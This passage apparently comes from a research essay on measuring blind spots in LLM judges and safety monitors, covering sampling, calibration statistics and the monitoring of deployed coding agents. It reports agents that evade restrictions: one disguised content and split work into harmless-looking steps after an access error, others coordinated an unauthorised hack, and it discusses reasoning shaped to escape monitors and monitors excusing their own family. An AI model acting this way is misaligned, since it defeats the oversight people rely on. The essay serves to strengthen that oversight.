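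Even with 100 cases from each family, the estimate is imprecise. Its margin of error depends on how often the judges disagree about individual transcripts. Suppose that on family A's cases, judge A alone flags 5 and judge B alone flags 25, and that on family B's cases, judge A alone flags 6 and judge B alone flags 9. The 95% margin is then about 12.5 points either way, so the true blind spot could be from about 4 to 30 points. Halving the margin would take about 400 cases from each family. A developer who tested ten traits separately without correcting for multiple tests would also have a 40% chance of finding at least one statistically significant blind spot if none existed.

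A harder problem is that one family's cases may be subtler than the other's. Suppose that neither judge treats the families differently, and that both catch 90% of obvious cases, but judge A catches only 45% of subtle ones while judge B catches 75%. If two-thirds of family A's cases are subtle and only one-third of family B's are, judge A will flag 60% of family A's cases and judge B will flag 80%. On family B's cases, they will flag 75% and 85%. The formula then gives a blind spot of 10 percentage points, even though there is none.

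This could easily happen. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) found that sycophancy was much easier to detect in some models than in others, and tended to be easiest in the models that flattered most. Researchers could reduce the problem by comparing cases of similar severity and subtlety, as rated by people who don't know which model produced each transcript.

The comparison should also include clean transcripts. If judge A also raises fewer false alarms than judge B on family A's clean transcripts, but not on family B's, it may be using a higher cut-off for its own family. Lowering that cut-off could then recover many of the missed cases. If judge A doesn't raise fewer false alarms on family A's clean transcripts, it is worse than judge B at telling that family's bad transcripts from its clean ones, and changing the cut-off won't help much.

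A blind spot of 17 points could have causes other than the shared trait. Judge A might be lenient toward everything its family does, or find its family's style hard to read. To test for this, researchers could repeat the comparison with a trait that judge A lacks but family A's agents can be instructed to show, such as one of Bloom's quirks. A blind spot of 17 points for sycophancy and about zero for the quirk would suggest that the shared trait is the cause. The strongest test would compare two copies of judge A, one trained to be sycophantic and the other kept as similar as possible in every other way.

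Like any comparison between judges, the crossed design can't detect a blind spot that every family shares, and some errors do seem to be this widespread. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges of computer-use agents and found that every judge's most common error was accepting an unfinished task as a success. This accounted for two-thirds of all errors, and the verdicts depended much more on the agent's account of its actions than on the screenshots.

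Sycophancy may be another example. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* found that general-purpose language models detected harmful sycophancy at close to chance. Smaller classifiers trained on labelled examples did better, so the text contained evidence that the general-purpose models failed to use.

LLM judges may share a model's mistaken description of itself. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that judges' ratings of a model's behaviour agreed with the model's own description of its traits in a way that human ratings of the same behaviour did not. If the human ratings are the right standard, two judges from different companies could agree with each other and with the model under study, and all three could be wrong.

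## How should a human calibration subset be drawn and used?

People who check an annotator should read transcripts from the model under study, including many that no annotator flagged. Their labels let a developer estimate the annotator's sensitivity and specificity for each trait and correct the rates it reports. The main human check in both Bloom and *Pressure Reveals Character* was to correlate the annotator's scores with human scores on 40 or 50 transcripts, but this kind of check can't reveal a blind spot.

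### Why a few dozen transcripts are too few

If 1% of transcripts have a trait, a random sample of 50 has about a 60% chance of containing none of them. Choosing transcripts with a wide range of scores doesn't solve the problem. Suppose people score 25 of 50 transcripts 9 out of 10 for misbehaviour and the other 25 a 1. The annotator gives the same scores except on the only two transcripts that contain flattery, which it scores 1 instead of 9. It has missed every case of flattery, but its correlation with the human scores is still 0.92.

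Overall agreement is also a poor measure, because when a trait's prevalence is 1%, an annotator that never flags anything agrees with people on 99% of transcripts. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if a judge is right in a share $r$ of cases, the rate it reports can be wrong by as much as $1-r$ in either direction. With 98% agreement, a true rate of 3% could be reported as anything from 1% to 5%.

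Only true cases carry information about sensitivity. To estimate a sensitivity of $q$ to within a margin $m$, with 95% confidence, people need about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,q(1-q)}{m^2}$$

true cases. For a sensitivity of 50% and a margin of 10 points, that is 96 cases. A sensitivity of 90% would need only 35, but the developer doesn't know the sensitivity in advance. At a prevalence of 1%, finding 96 cases by random sampling means reading some 9,600 transcripts. At ten minutes each, that would take 1,600 hours for a single trait in a single model.

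### Which transcripts people should read

A developer can find cases much faster by grouping transcripts by the annotators' labels and having people read a different share of each group. In an invented example, annotator A, from the same family as the model under study, and annotator B, from another family, both label 10,000 transcripts. People then read every transcript that A flagged, a third of those that only B flagged, and a random 300 of the rest.

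| Group | Transcripts | People read | Cases found | Weight | Estimated cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 200 | 200 | 150 | 1 | 150 |
| Only B flags | 150 | 50 | 30 | 3 | 90 |
| Neither flags | 9,650 | 300 | 2 | 32.2 | 64 |

Each transcript that people read has a weight equal to the number of transcripts it represents. The weighted total is about 304 cases, and A caught 150 of them, so its sensitivity is about 49%. Without the weights, A would seem to have caught 150 of 182 cases, or 82%, because people read all the transcripts A flagged but few of those it didn't. A random sample of 550 transcripts would have contained only 16 or 17 cases, compared with the 182 found here.

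A family blind spot would show up among the transcripts that only B flagged. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) used Petri to audit Claude Opus 4.8, among other models, with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as judges. One of the traits they scored was following the user against the system prompt, for example by skipping an approval step. In one set of Opus 4.8 transcripts, the Claude judge never scored this trait above 4 out of 10, while the GPT judge scored it 5 or higher in 17 of them, typically where the Claude judge had rated the model's behaviour admirable. This could be a shared blind spot or an overly strict GPT judge. Reading the 17 transcripts wouldn't take long and could help show which, but nobody labelled them by hand for that trait.

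Reading only the transcripts on which annotators disagree would miss errors that every annotator makes, and these can be common. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models from five developers judged feedback on students' Python programs. All 14 missed more than a quarter of the feedback that people had found invalid. Finding such errors requires people to read a random sample of the transcripts that no annotator flagged.

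That sample also accounts for most of the uncertainty. In the example, finding two cases in 300 transcripts is compatible with about 8 to 230 cases in the whole group. A's sensitivity could therefore be between about 32% and 61%, even if the other two groups were known exactly. The developer would do best to spend any extra reading time on this group. If the annotators give scores, people could oversample transcripts just below the cut-off, as long as every transcript keeps some known chance of selection.

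A group could contain many cases even if people find none in a random sample. If the true rate in the group is $p$, the chance of finding none in $n$ random transcripts is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. Finding no cases in 300 transcripts is consistent with a rate of about 1%, or 96 hidden cases in a group of 9,650. A's sensitivity could then be as low as 45%, rather than the 63% estimated from the cases people found. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 transcripts with no cases.

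Annotators sometimes refuse or return an unusable answer, and those transcripts need their own group. In the Python study, 9.7% of the judges' outputs had no usable label. When these were counted carelessly, a majority vote of the judges misestimated one model's share of valid feedback by 14.8 percentage points. After Jain and colleagues repaired most of the missing labels, the largest error was 4.8 points.

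The readers shouldn't know which model produced a transcript, which group it came from or how the annotators labelled it. A reader who sees an annotator's verdict and reasons may adopt its mistakes, and then the human labels are no longer an independent check. Ahlqvist and colleagues redacted the model's name and anonymised the judges for nearly all their human ratings, but the rater still saw every judge's score and justification. A developer who wants readers to benefit from the annotators' evidence could record each reader's initial label, then show the evidence and record any change.

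### Correcting the reported rate

A weighted sample like the one above gives the prevalence directly, at about 3.0%. For later batches of transcripts from the same model, the developer can correct the annotator's rate without more reading. Rearranging the earlier equation for the flagged share $p$ gives the prevalence $\theta$ in terms of the sensitivity $q_1$ and the specificity $q_0$:

$$\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

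*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on screening tests.

Suppose the annotator flags 2% of transcripts and its specificity is 99.5%. With a sensitivity of 50%, the corrected prevalence is $0.015/0.495 = 3.0\%$. With a sensitivity of 80%, it is $0.015/0.795 = 1.9\%$. If a developer measured a sensitivity of 80% on another family's transcripts, but the true figure for its own model's transcripts was 50%, the corrected rate would be more than a third too low and slightly further from the true rate than the uncorrected 2%.

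Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the calibration transcripts have a different prevalence from the ones being measured, as long as the annotator's error rates are the same in both. A shared blind spot breaks this condition. If the borrowed values are $q_1'$ and $q_0'$, the formulas in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* imply that the corrected rate will be wrong by

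$$\frac{\theta(q_1-q_1')-(1-\theta)(q_0-q_0')}{q_0'+q_1'-1}.$$

The denominator is small for a poor annotator, which magnifies any mismatch. For a rare trait, a mismatch in specificity matters far more than an equal mismatch in sensitivity. At a prevalence of 3%, a mismatch of half a percentage point in specificity shifts the result about as much as a mismatch of 16 percentage points in sensitivity.

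*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also contains an example with real models. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, assessed whether the reasoning in answers to biology questions by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B led to the correct choice. The Gemma judge accepted 97.5% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. The Mistral judge had almost the same gap, at 98.8% and 74.6%, so the gap apparently arose because Gemma 3's answers were harder to judge, not because the Gemma judge was harsher toward its own family.

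Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the Gemma judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 3 11.5 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with error rates measured on Qwen's answers widened the gap to 21.8 points, and the true difference was well outside the 95% interval. An annotator's error rates can therefore differ between models for reasons unrelated to family, so each model needs its own human labels even when the annotator comes from another developer.

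Those labels still leave a wide margin of error. If people label $m_1$ true cases and $m_0$ clean transcripts, and the annotator labels $n$ transcripts, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+\dfrac{(1-\theta)^2q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+\dfrac{\theta^2q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}.$$

With 10,000 transcripts, 100 labelled cases and 1,000 labelled clean transcripts, the estimate of 3.0% has a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points either way. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling a small pilot sample, with about ten of each kind, and then dividing the remaining effort to minimize the variance. In this example, that would be four or five clean transcripts for each case. A developer looking for a blind spot would instead want as many cases as possible.

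### Spreading a few labels over many models

Labelling each new model's output by hand takes people a lot of time. Jain and colleagues tried to avoid this by estimating the judges' error rates once and applying them to all models. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, and the same 14 judged all of it. People labelled the feedback from six of the models. The team added five of these to an existing dataset, and labelling those five took about 200 hours.

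The judges typically accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the labelled feedback was invalid, so a judge with those two rates would be right about 91% of the time. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a summary by the National University of Singapore group behind the study, describes such judges as rubber-stamping nearly everything, a problem that their high accuracy hides.

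The team compared two remedies, a veto and a regression. The veto marks feedback as invalid if at least 4 of the 14 judges object. Its largest error in estimating a model's share of valid feedback was 2.8 points. The regression applies the prevalence equation to every combination of model and judge. It uses 196 observed acceptance rates to estimate 42 unknowns (one quality for each model and two error rates for each judge), and human labels keep the judges' leniency from biasing the estimates. Without human labels, the regression's largest error was 15.8 points. With five labelled models, its error on the sixth averaged 1.2 points.

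The regression assumes that each judge has the same error rates for every model, which Jain and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. If a judge missed more faults in feedback from models in its own family, the regression could overestimate how much of their feedback was valid. The small errors in the regression's estimates suggest that this didn't matter much here, but the test was fairly easy. Five of the six labelled models had between 92.8% and 95.4% valid feedback, so a guess of 93% would have been within 2.4 points for all five.

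Judges can also produce an accurate total while missing most of the faults. The veto caught 31% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19% for a majority vote. Either method may be good enough for choosing between models but would not be much use for finding the transcripts that need attention.

### How many human labels an annotator can save

Prediction-powered inference avoids any assumption that error rates carry over. It takes the annotator's average over a large number of unread transcripts and adds the average difference between the human and machine labels on a smaller random sample from the same model. If $\hat y$ is the annotator's label and $y$ the human one, with $N$ unread transcripts and $n$ read ones, the estimate is

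$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat y_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-\hat y_j).$$

Suppose the annotator flags 2% of 9,000 unread transcripts. People read a random sample of 1,000 others and find 30 cases, while the annotator flags 20 transcripts in that sample, 15 of them correctly. The human rate in the sample is 1 point higher than the annotator's, so adding 1 point to the 2% gives an estimate of 3.0%. The margin of error is about 0.9 points, compared with 1.1 points from the human labels alone. If people read some groups more heavily than others, the differences between human and annotator labels need the same weights as before.

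The annotator contributes little here because it misses so many cases. A refined version of the method blends the estimate with the plain human average, which keeps a bad annotator from making the result worse than human labels alone. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method of this kind can do better than the refined version when the labels are yes or no. At best, it makes each human label worth

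$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the human and machine labels. If the judge is right no more often than the model it evaluates, $\rho^2$ is at most one half. The annotator can then save at most half of the human labels, however many transcripts it reads.

For behaviour labels, an annotator can save more than half of the human reading only if it is right more often than the model avoids the trait. If a model misbehaves in 3% of transcripts, the annotator must label more than 97% of them correctly. An annotator with 99.5% specificity and 80% sensitivity is right 98.9% of the time and could save about two-thirds of the reading. If a blind spot lowers its sensitivity to 50%, it is still right 98% of the time but could save only about 37%. Developers therefore need more human labels for the traits that the annotator tends to miss.

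Savings were usually below the theoretical maximum. Dorner and colleagues tested yes-or-no verdicts from GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B on MMLU. Even when used in the best possible way, these verdicts saved more than half the labels only when the evaluated model was Llama 2 7B, which was much weaker than its judges. When GPT-4 compared chatbot answers, its verdicts always saved less than half the labels.

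The limit applies to random samples, and choosing transcripts more cleverly can help. It also doesn't apply where judging is much easier than doing the task. Noticing that an agent deleted a forbidden file may be such a case, but a subtle misreport in a long session is probably harder to notice.

### Using human labels to choose and improve the annotator

Human labels can also show which annotator or prompt to use. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared several judges that labeled transcripts for awareness of being tested. At least one judge flagged 72 of the 352 audit transcripts, and one of the researchers rated 65 of those 72 by hand.

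| Judge | Traits scored per call | Correlation with human ratings | Average error (points out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | One | 0.82 | 1.60 |
| Claude Opus 5 | All | 0.76 | 1.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | One | 0.70 | 1.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | One | 0.25 | 2.80 |
| Average of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | One | 0.80 | 1.45 |

Petri's standard judge scores about 40 traits in one call. With that prompt, Claude Opus 5 scored awareness a full point lower than the human rater on average. When it scored one trait per call using the same definition, the gap shrank to 0.15 points. The team switched to this prompt and averaged the Claude and GPT judges' scores, and this average had the smallest error.

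The comparison could rule out GPT-5.4, but it couldn't detect a shared blind spot. As the researchers point out, nobody rated the 280 transcripts that no judge had flagged. The correlations also pool four target models, and only ten of the rated transcripts came from a GPT model, so a judge could have been less accurate on its own family without changing the correlations much. The team also chose the judges and measured their accuracy on the same 65 transcripts, which tends to make the chosen judges look slightly more accurate than they are. A developer should set aside some human labels for the final measurement.

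*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of prompting a model to grade material that experts had already graded. The material included student essays, attempts to get harmful output from models, biology answers and agents' attempts to order DNA. Giving the model one rubric in one call worked best overall. Splitting the rubric into weighted sub-criteria did worse, as did having a model rewrite it.

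This result is compatible with the benefit of asking about one trait at a time, because RAND's single rubric called for one score, whereas Petri's standard prompt calls for dozens. Both studies therefore support asking one clear question per call. The single-rubric grader's average error was 9 to 25 percentage points lower than that of the baseline graders, but the baselines used the same rubric with weaker models, so much of the difference probably came from the stronger model.

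Some of RAND's more elaborate methods tuned the prompt or its weights on examples that one model wrote and another graded. Automatic prompt optimisation often overfitted to these examples, which suggests that model-made labels are a poor replacement for human ones at this step. Model-made labels could also pass on the errors that the developer is trying to find.

People can also write a correct answer for the judge to use as a reference. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) collected expert verdicts on 1,200 answers by six models to questions on finance, maths and reasoning. Five of the models then judged single answers as correct or incorrect. On questions that GPT-4o had itself answered correctly, its kappa with the experts rose from 0.46 without a reference answer to 0.59 with a human-written one. On questions it had got wrong, kappa rose from 0.16 to 0.81. Using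 its own answer as the reference on those questions didn't help, and kappa was 0.13.

Human references also greatly reduced self-preference, the judges' tendency to accept their own incorrect answers more often than other models' incorrect answers. GPT-4o's answers worked nearly as well as references once experts had verified them, so being correct mattered more than being human-written. Verification is essential because, when the team reviewed 40 GPT-4-written references from an existing benchmark, 15 were wrong or had invalid reasoning.

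For an agent transcript, the equivalent of a reference answer is a note of the relevant facts, such as which files the agent was allowed to delete and whether the tests really passed. People can write such a note once for a test scenario and reuse it for every model they audit, which takes less work than labelling each transcript. This is impractical for ordinary user conversations, where nobody knows the facts in advance. The note would also do little to correct an annotator that correctly identifies what happened but labels it acceptable.

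### When the human labels are wrong

People disagree, get tired and can have the same blind spots as the models. Even with a reference solution, the three annotators who graded each answer in *No Free Labels* all gave the same definite verdict on only 54% of answers. Krumdick and colleagues excluded the 14% without a clear consensus. Doing so is reasonable for comparing judges, but it removes the ambiguous cases on which an annotator is likely to do worst.

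Treating a majority vote as the truth also hides how well a person would have done. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) suggests grouping items by how much people agree and, within each group, comparing the judge with a person whose rating is held out. If the judge matches the other readers on 70% of contested transcripts and the held-out person matches them on 72%, the judge is doing about as well as a person. If the figures on undisputed transcripts are 80% and 98%, the judge is missing something that people can see. The paper also warns that selecting items by disagreement can change conclusions about a judge, which is another reason to weight the results back.

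Even a low human error rate can make a blind spot appear where none exists. In the earlier sampling example, suppose the readers wrongly mark 1% of clean transcripts as cases. They would find about three extra cases among the 300 transcripts that neither annotator flagged. Each stands for 32 transcripts, so the estimate would gain about 96 cases that don't exist, and A's apparent sensitivity would fall from 49% to 38%. A second, independent reader should check every case found in this group, which takes little time because there are so few.

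A second look at those cases won't recover the ones the first reader missed. If readers miss the same share of cases in every group, the estimated prevalence will be too low, but the annotator's sensitivity will still be right because the cases it caught and the cases it missed are undercounted in the same proportion. If readers overlook the same subtle cases as the annotator, its sensitivity will look too high. To measure how often readers catch faults, a developer can mix in transcripts with planted faults and see what share the readers find. Planted faults may be more obvious than natural ones, so that share is probably an upper limit.

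Dev and colleagues recommend validating automated graders against domain experts. In their small pilot, three non-experts graded essays and another three graded biology answers, and the best model grader matched or beat them at less than a thousandth of the cost. Replacing non-expert readers with a model may therefore lose little accuracy, but it would remove the independent check. Dorner and colleagues point out that the limit on saved labels also applies when people do the labeling, so labels from poorly instructed crowdworkers may need correcting in the same way as a model's.

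Expertise helps less when the readers like the behaviour they are supposed to flag. Someone who enjoys warm, agreeable answers may not see them as flattery, and a model trained to please such people may not either. Evidence from outside the transcript can settle some of these cases. A file log shows whether the agent deleted something, and asking the model the same question while posing as users with opposite opinions shows whether its answer depends on what the user wants to hear.

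## What does this mean for monitoring deployed systems?

When a developer uses one of its own models to monitor another, a shared blind spot can go unnoticed for months, because people usually read only the transcripts that the monitor flags. A strong related model may still be the best main monitor. But its alerts can't show what it misses, so people, an unrelated model, or both also need to read some of the transcripts it doesn't flag.

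### OpenAI's monitor for its coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it uses GPT-5.4 Thinking to monitor the coding agents its staff use. These agents can reach some company systems, read the code behind the safeguards and sometimes try to change it. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the monitor reviews each session, including the agent's written reasoning and tool calls, within 30 minutes of its end. The monitor looks for conduct that goes against the user's intent or the company's rules, gives suspicious sessions a category and severity level, and alerts staff, who investigate. At the time, it covered more than 99.9% of the traffic.

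The monitor processed tens of millions of sessions over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them because staff were testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest alert level, which is meant for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming.

In one flagged session, an agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it. It disguised suspicious content and split the work into steps that each looked harmless, then switched to an approach that respected the restriction. OpenAI's instructions to the agent had encouraged such workarounds. Rewriting the instructions made similar incidents less frequent but didn't end them.

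The monitor also flagged every incident that employees had reported separately, along with others that might have gone unnoticed. This shows that the monitor can recognise the kind of problem employees notice. If employees came across incidents at random, this result would also put an upper bound on the monitor's miss rate. For example, 30 reports with no misses would suggest a miss rate below about 10%.

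But employees tend to notice obvious incidents, such as a deleted file or a broken build, and have little reason to complain about an agent that quietly bypassed a restriction and delivered working code. Suppose there were 500 incidents, 100 obvious and 400 subtle, and the monitor caught all the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones. If employees reported 30 of the obvious incidents, the monitor would have flagged all 30 and found 150 others. This would be consistent with both of OpenAI's findings, yet the monitor would have missed 64% of the incidents.

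To calculate a miss rate, OpenAI would need to know how many incidents both the employees and the monitor missed. OpenAI says it can't yet measure this rate confidently on real traffic. In a separate test, its latest monitor caught every agent that tried to sabotage code changes, but the company says the test was easier than real deployment in several ways.

The March figures, which showed five months without a top-level alert in one stream of traffic, were also a poor guide to what OpenAI's agents would later do elsewhere. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in which, over several days, OpenAI agents coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents used a shared message board that nobody had authorised. An incident can escape monitoring because no monitor covers the traffic or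 nobody acts on an alert, so this one isn't evidence of a shared blind spot.

Anthropic also uses Claude models to monitor its internal traffic, but neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind seems to have published a comparable account. The closest equivalent is the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. The report assessed the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each of which gave METR access to its most capable internal models.

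### The newest model as its own monitor

When an OpenAI researcher shared the work online, a reader objected that the company was using its latest model to monitor itself, and asked whether the model would simply not report itself if it began to scheme. The researcher agreed that this was a concern and that OpenAI needed to watch for collusion, but thought it made sense on balance to rely mainly on the most powerful models. One reason was that the main problem seen so far was models focusing too much on completing the task, or seeming to complete it. OpenAI also has several monitors, including older models, read each run.

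That is a reasonable answer to the worry about collusion, because an agent too eager to finish its task has no obvious reason to protect another agent. It is weaker against shared blind spots, which don't require intent to deceive. A model that bypasses restrictions to finish a task might also excuse another agent for doing so. In Apollo Research's study of coding agents, for example, Claude judges often noticed a violation but discounted it.

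The same study offers some support for OpenAI's choice, since GPT-5.4 was one of the two judges that discounted violations least. But the study didn't test whether GPT-5.4 was equally strict with agents from its own family.

Older models can help monitor the newest one for a trait it acquired recently. They will help less if the trait has been in the family for several generations, because they may share it. Another reader pointed out that smaller models might have inherited faults from the larger models they learned from, and that OpenAI's older models aren't necessarily cheaper to run. OpenAI could learn a lot from how often an older monitor flags a session that the newest one passes, especially if people then read those sessions.

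### Misses that nobody reviews

A developer who reviews only alerts can measure how many are justified but cannot find the incidents the monitor missed. Relying on these reviews can even lead the developer to make the monitor worse. Suppose agents cause 2,000 incidents and the monitor raises 1,000 alerts, of which reviewers confirm 600. The developer then rewrites the monitor's instructions to reduce false alarms, and it raises 500 alerts, of which 450 are real. The share of justified alerts rises from 60% to 90%, but the monitor's sensitivity, the share of incidents it catches, falls from 30% to 22.5%. The developer would see only the improvement, because measuring sensitivity requires knowing about the missed incidents.

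The reported rate of misconduct will also be too low, because once reviewers have removed the false alarms, nothing makes up for the misses.

Even a count of zero is hard to interpret. If there have been $N$ cases of some serious behaviour and the monitor catches each with probability $q$, the chance that it catches none is

$$(1-q)^N.$$

A monitor with a sensitivity of 50% has about a 6% chance of missing all four cases if there are four. With a sensitivity of 10%, the chance of missing every case is still about 5% when there are 28, and with a sensitivity of 2%, it is about 5% when there are 148. A monitor that always labels the behaviour acceptable will miss every case, even if it checks tens of millions of sessions.

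### Trends that come from the monitor

Developers often replace the monitor when they replace the agent. For instance, Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.1 used the preceding model as the judge. If the company keeps doing this, each new model will have a new judge, and the measured rate can change even if the agents' behaviour doesn't.

In an invented example, the old and new agents each cause 4 incidents per 10,000 sessions. The old monitor catches 60% of each agent's incidents. The new monitor catches 75% of the old agent's incidents but only 40% of the new agent's, because it shares more of the new agent's habits.

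| Confirmed incidents per 10,000 sessions | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Old monitor | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| New monitor | 3.0 | 1.6 |

A developer who changes the agent and the monitor at once will see the rate fall from 2.4 to 1.6, an apparent improvement of a third. Running each monitor on both agents' sessions would reveal the problem, because the old monitor shows no change while the new one shows a fall of almost half. People would still have to read some of the new agent's sessions, including ones that neither monitor flagged, to find out which monitor is right.

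The comparison takes little extra work if the developer already runs several monitors, as OpenAI does. But the developer has to save old transcripts and keep running the old monitor for a while after each upgrade. The agent's tasks and the definition of an incident should stay the same across the two sets of sessions.

### Training on the monitor's labels

A blind spot can do more lasting harm if the developer trains new models on the monitor's labels. Suppose agents break a rule in two ways, each in 5% of sessions. The monitor catches the obvious violation 90% of the time, but catches the other, which looks like helpful initiative, only 10% of the time.

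The developer trains the next agent only on sessions that succeeded and raised no alert. Sessions that broke the rule succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 50% for clean sessions, because ignoring a restriction often makes a task easier. If the monitor raises no false alarms and the new agent reproduces the mix of behaviour it trained on, the rates change as follows:

| Share of sessions | Before training | After training |
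|---|---|---|
| Obvious violations | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| Violations that look helpful | 5.0% | 8.2% |
| All violations | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Rate the monitor reports | 5.0% | 1.6% |

The reported rate falls by two-thirds, but the true rate hardly changes. The violations that the monitor tends to label as acceptable become more common, and if the developer uses the new model as the next monitor, it may label them as acceptable even more often.

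No published case seems to show a developer entrenching a trait this way. The closest evidence is *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, in which models trained on a judge's scores picked up the judge's preference. Real training would also use other rewards and tests, which might catch the problem.

Rewarding or punishing a model for its written reasoning may also teach it to write reasoning that monitors don't flag. OpenAI tries not to grade this reasoning during training but has disclosed that it accidentally did for several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear drop in how useful the reasoning was to monitors, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It expects that enough grading would make the reasoning less useful for monitoring.

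Developers can still learn from a monitor's alerts without training on its labels. OpenAI responded to the "Access is denied" case by changing the agent's instructions, which is easier to reverse than training. If a developer does train on the labels, it should measure the result with a monitor that had no part in the training, preferably one from another model family.

### A stronger relative or a weaker outsider

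If a developer can run only one monitor, it should usually choose the more accurate one, since switching to a monitor from a different model family tends to reduce shared errors only modestly. A severe blind spot can complicate that choice, for example if 100 of the 1,000 incidents that agents cause are of a kind that a monitor from their own family tends to excuse.

| Incidents caught | Ordinary (900) | Often excused (100) | Total |
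|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger, related monitor | 765 | 10 | 775 |
| Weaker, unrelated monitor | 585 | 60 | 645 |

Replacing the related monitor with the unrelated one would find at least 50 more of the incidents that the related monitor often excuses, but 130 fewer incidents overall. This is worthwhile only if the excused incidents are much more serious than the rest. Using both is better, and the unrelated monitor can be valuable as a second monitor even though it is weaker.

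A second monitor would add work because people would have to review its false alarms. OpenAI's monitor raised about 1,000 moderate alerts in tens of millions of sessions, so even if all of them were false, the false-alarm rate would be below 1 in 10,000. A second monitor that raised a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 sessions would produce 10,000 for every 10 million sessions. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take almost 1,700 hours.

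Running the second monitor on a random 2% of the sessions would cut this to about 200 false alarms and 33 hours of review. It would catch few incidents directly, but it could reveal a kind of incident that the main monitor keeps missing. The developer could then rewrite the main monitor's instructions or send similar sessions to the second monitor.

The rule for combining the monitors' verdicts also affects which behaviour triggers an alert. If a panel has two related monitors and one unrelated monitor, and an alert requires a majority, behaviour that both related monitors wrongly accept won't trigger an alert even if the unrelated monitor flags it. Alerting on any single flag avoids this but passes on every monitor's false alarms. A compromise is to alert immediately when at least two monitors flag a session, and to have people read a sample of the sessions that only one flagged.

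Developers may also choose monitors from the agent's own model family to make checks faster. OpenAI's system reads sessions after they have ended, but faster checks could eventually stop an action before the agent takes it. The fastest option may be to ask the agent about its own action in the same conversation. This can cause self-attribution bias, which asking in a fresh conversation avoids.

### When nobody else may read the traffic

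A developer may be unable to send confidential transcripts to a competitor's model, even though that would be the most useful second check. It could instead run an open-weight model from another family on its own computers, so no data leaves the company. That model may be weaker than the developer's own. It may also have been trained on the developer's outputs without the developer knowing, in which case it could share some of the same blind spots.

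Customer data is a harder problem. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* describes Private Safety Processing, in which OpenAI's safety systems analyse customer content that its staff can't see. The content can stay on infrastructure the customer controls. After the analysis, the systems discard the data and keep only narrowly defined signals about any abuse they detected.

This protects customers' privacy while allowing some monitoring, but it leaves very little data for checking the monitor. OpenAI's staff can't read a sample of the unflagged content or run a better monitor on it later. The developer would have to measure the monitor's sensitivity on other traffic and assume it is the same on customers' content, which is unsafe if a blind spot is specific to certain tasks. Customers could help by labelling a small sample themselves or by running an unrelated monitor on the content before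 discarding it.

Privacy also limits what people can read inside a company. OpenAI's internal system sends human reviewers only the sessions that appear problematic, which OpenAI argues helps limit wider review of its staff's work. Randomly reviewing unflagged sessions would weaken that protection, though a developer could reduce the intrusion by removing names and telling employees in advance that reviewers may read a small sample.

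Random human review can reveal common faults that the monitor labels acceptable, but finding rare ones this way takes far too much reading. To find those, reviewers should concentrate on sessions with some independent sign of risk, such as a permission error, a deleted file or a flag from an unrelated monitor. Logs are especially useful because they don't depend on any model's judgment of what is acceptable. Reviewers still need a small random sample, since a list of warning signs will omit problems that nobody has thought of.

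### Access for outside assessors

Independent assessors can look for blind spots in traffic that a developer won't send to a competitor's model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model isn't enough, because serious risks can arise earlier, during internal use. Some of those risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment, which an outsider can't check by querying the released model.

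Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to its employees'. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, but outside evaluators could examine that material and publish their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic also said that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess.

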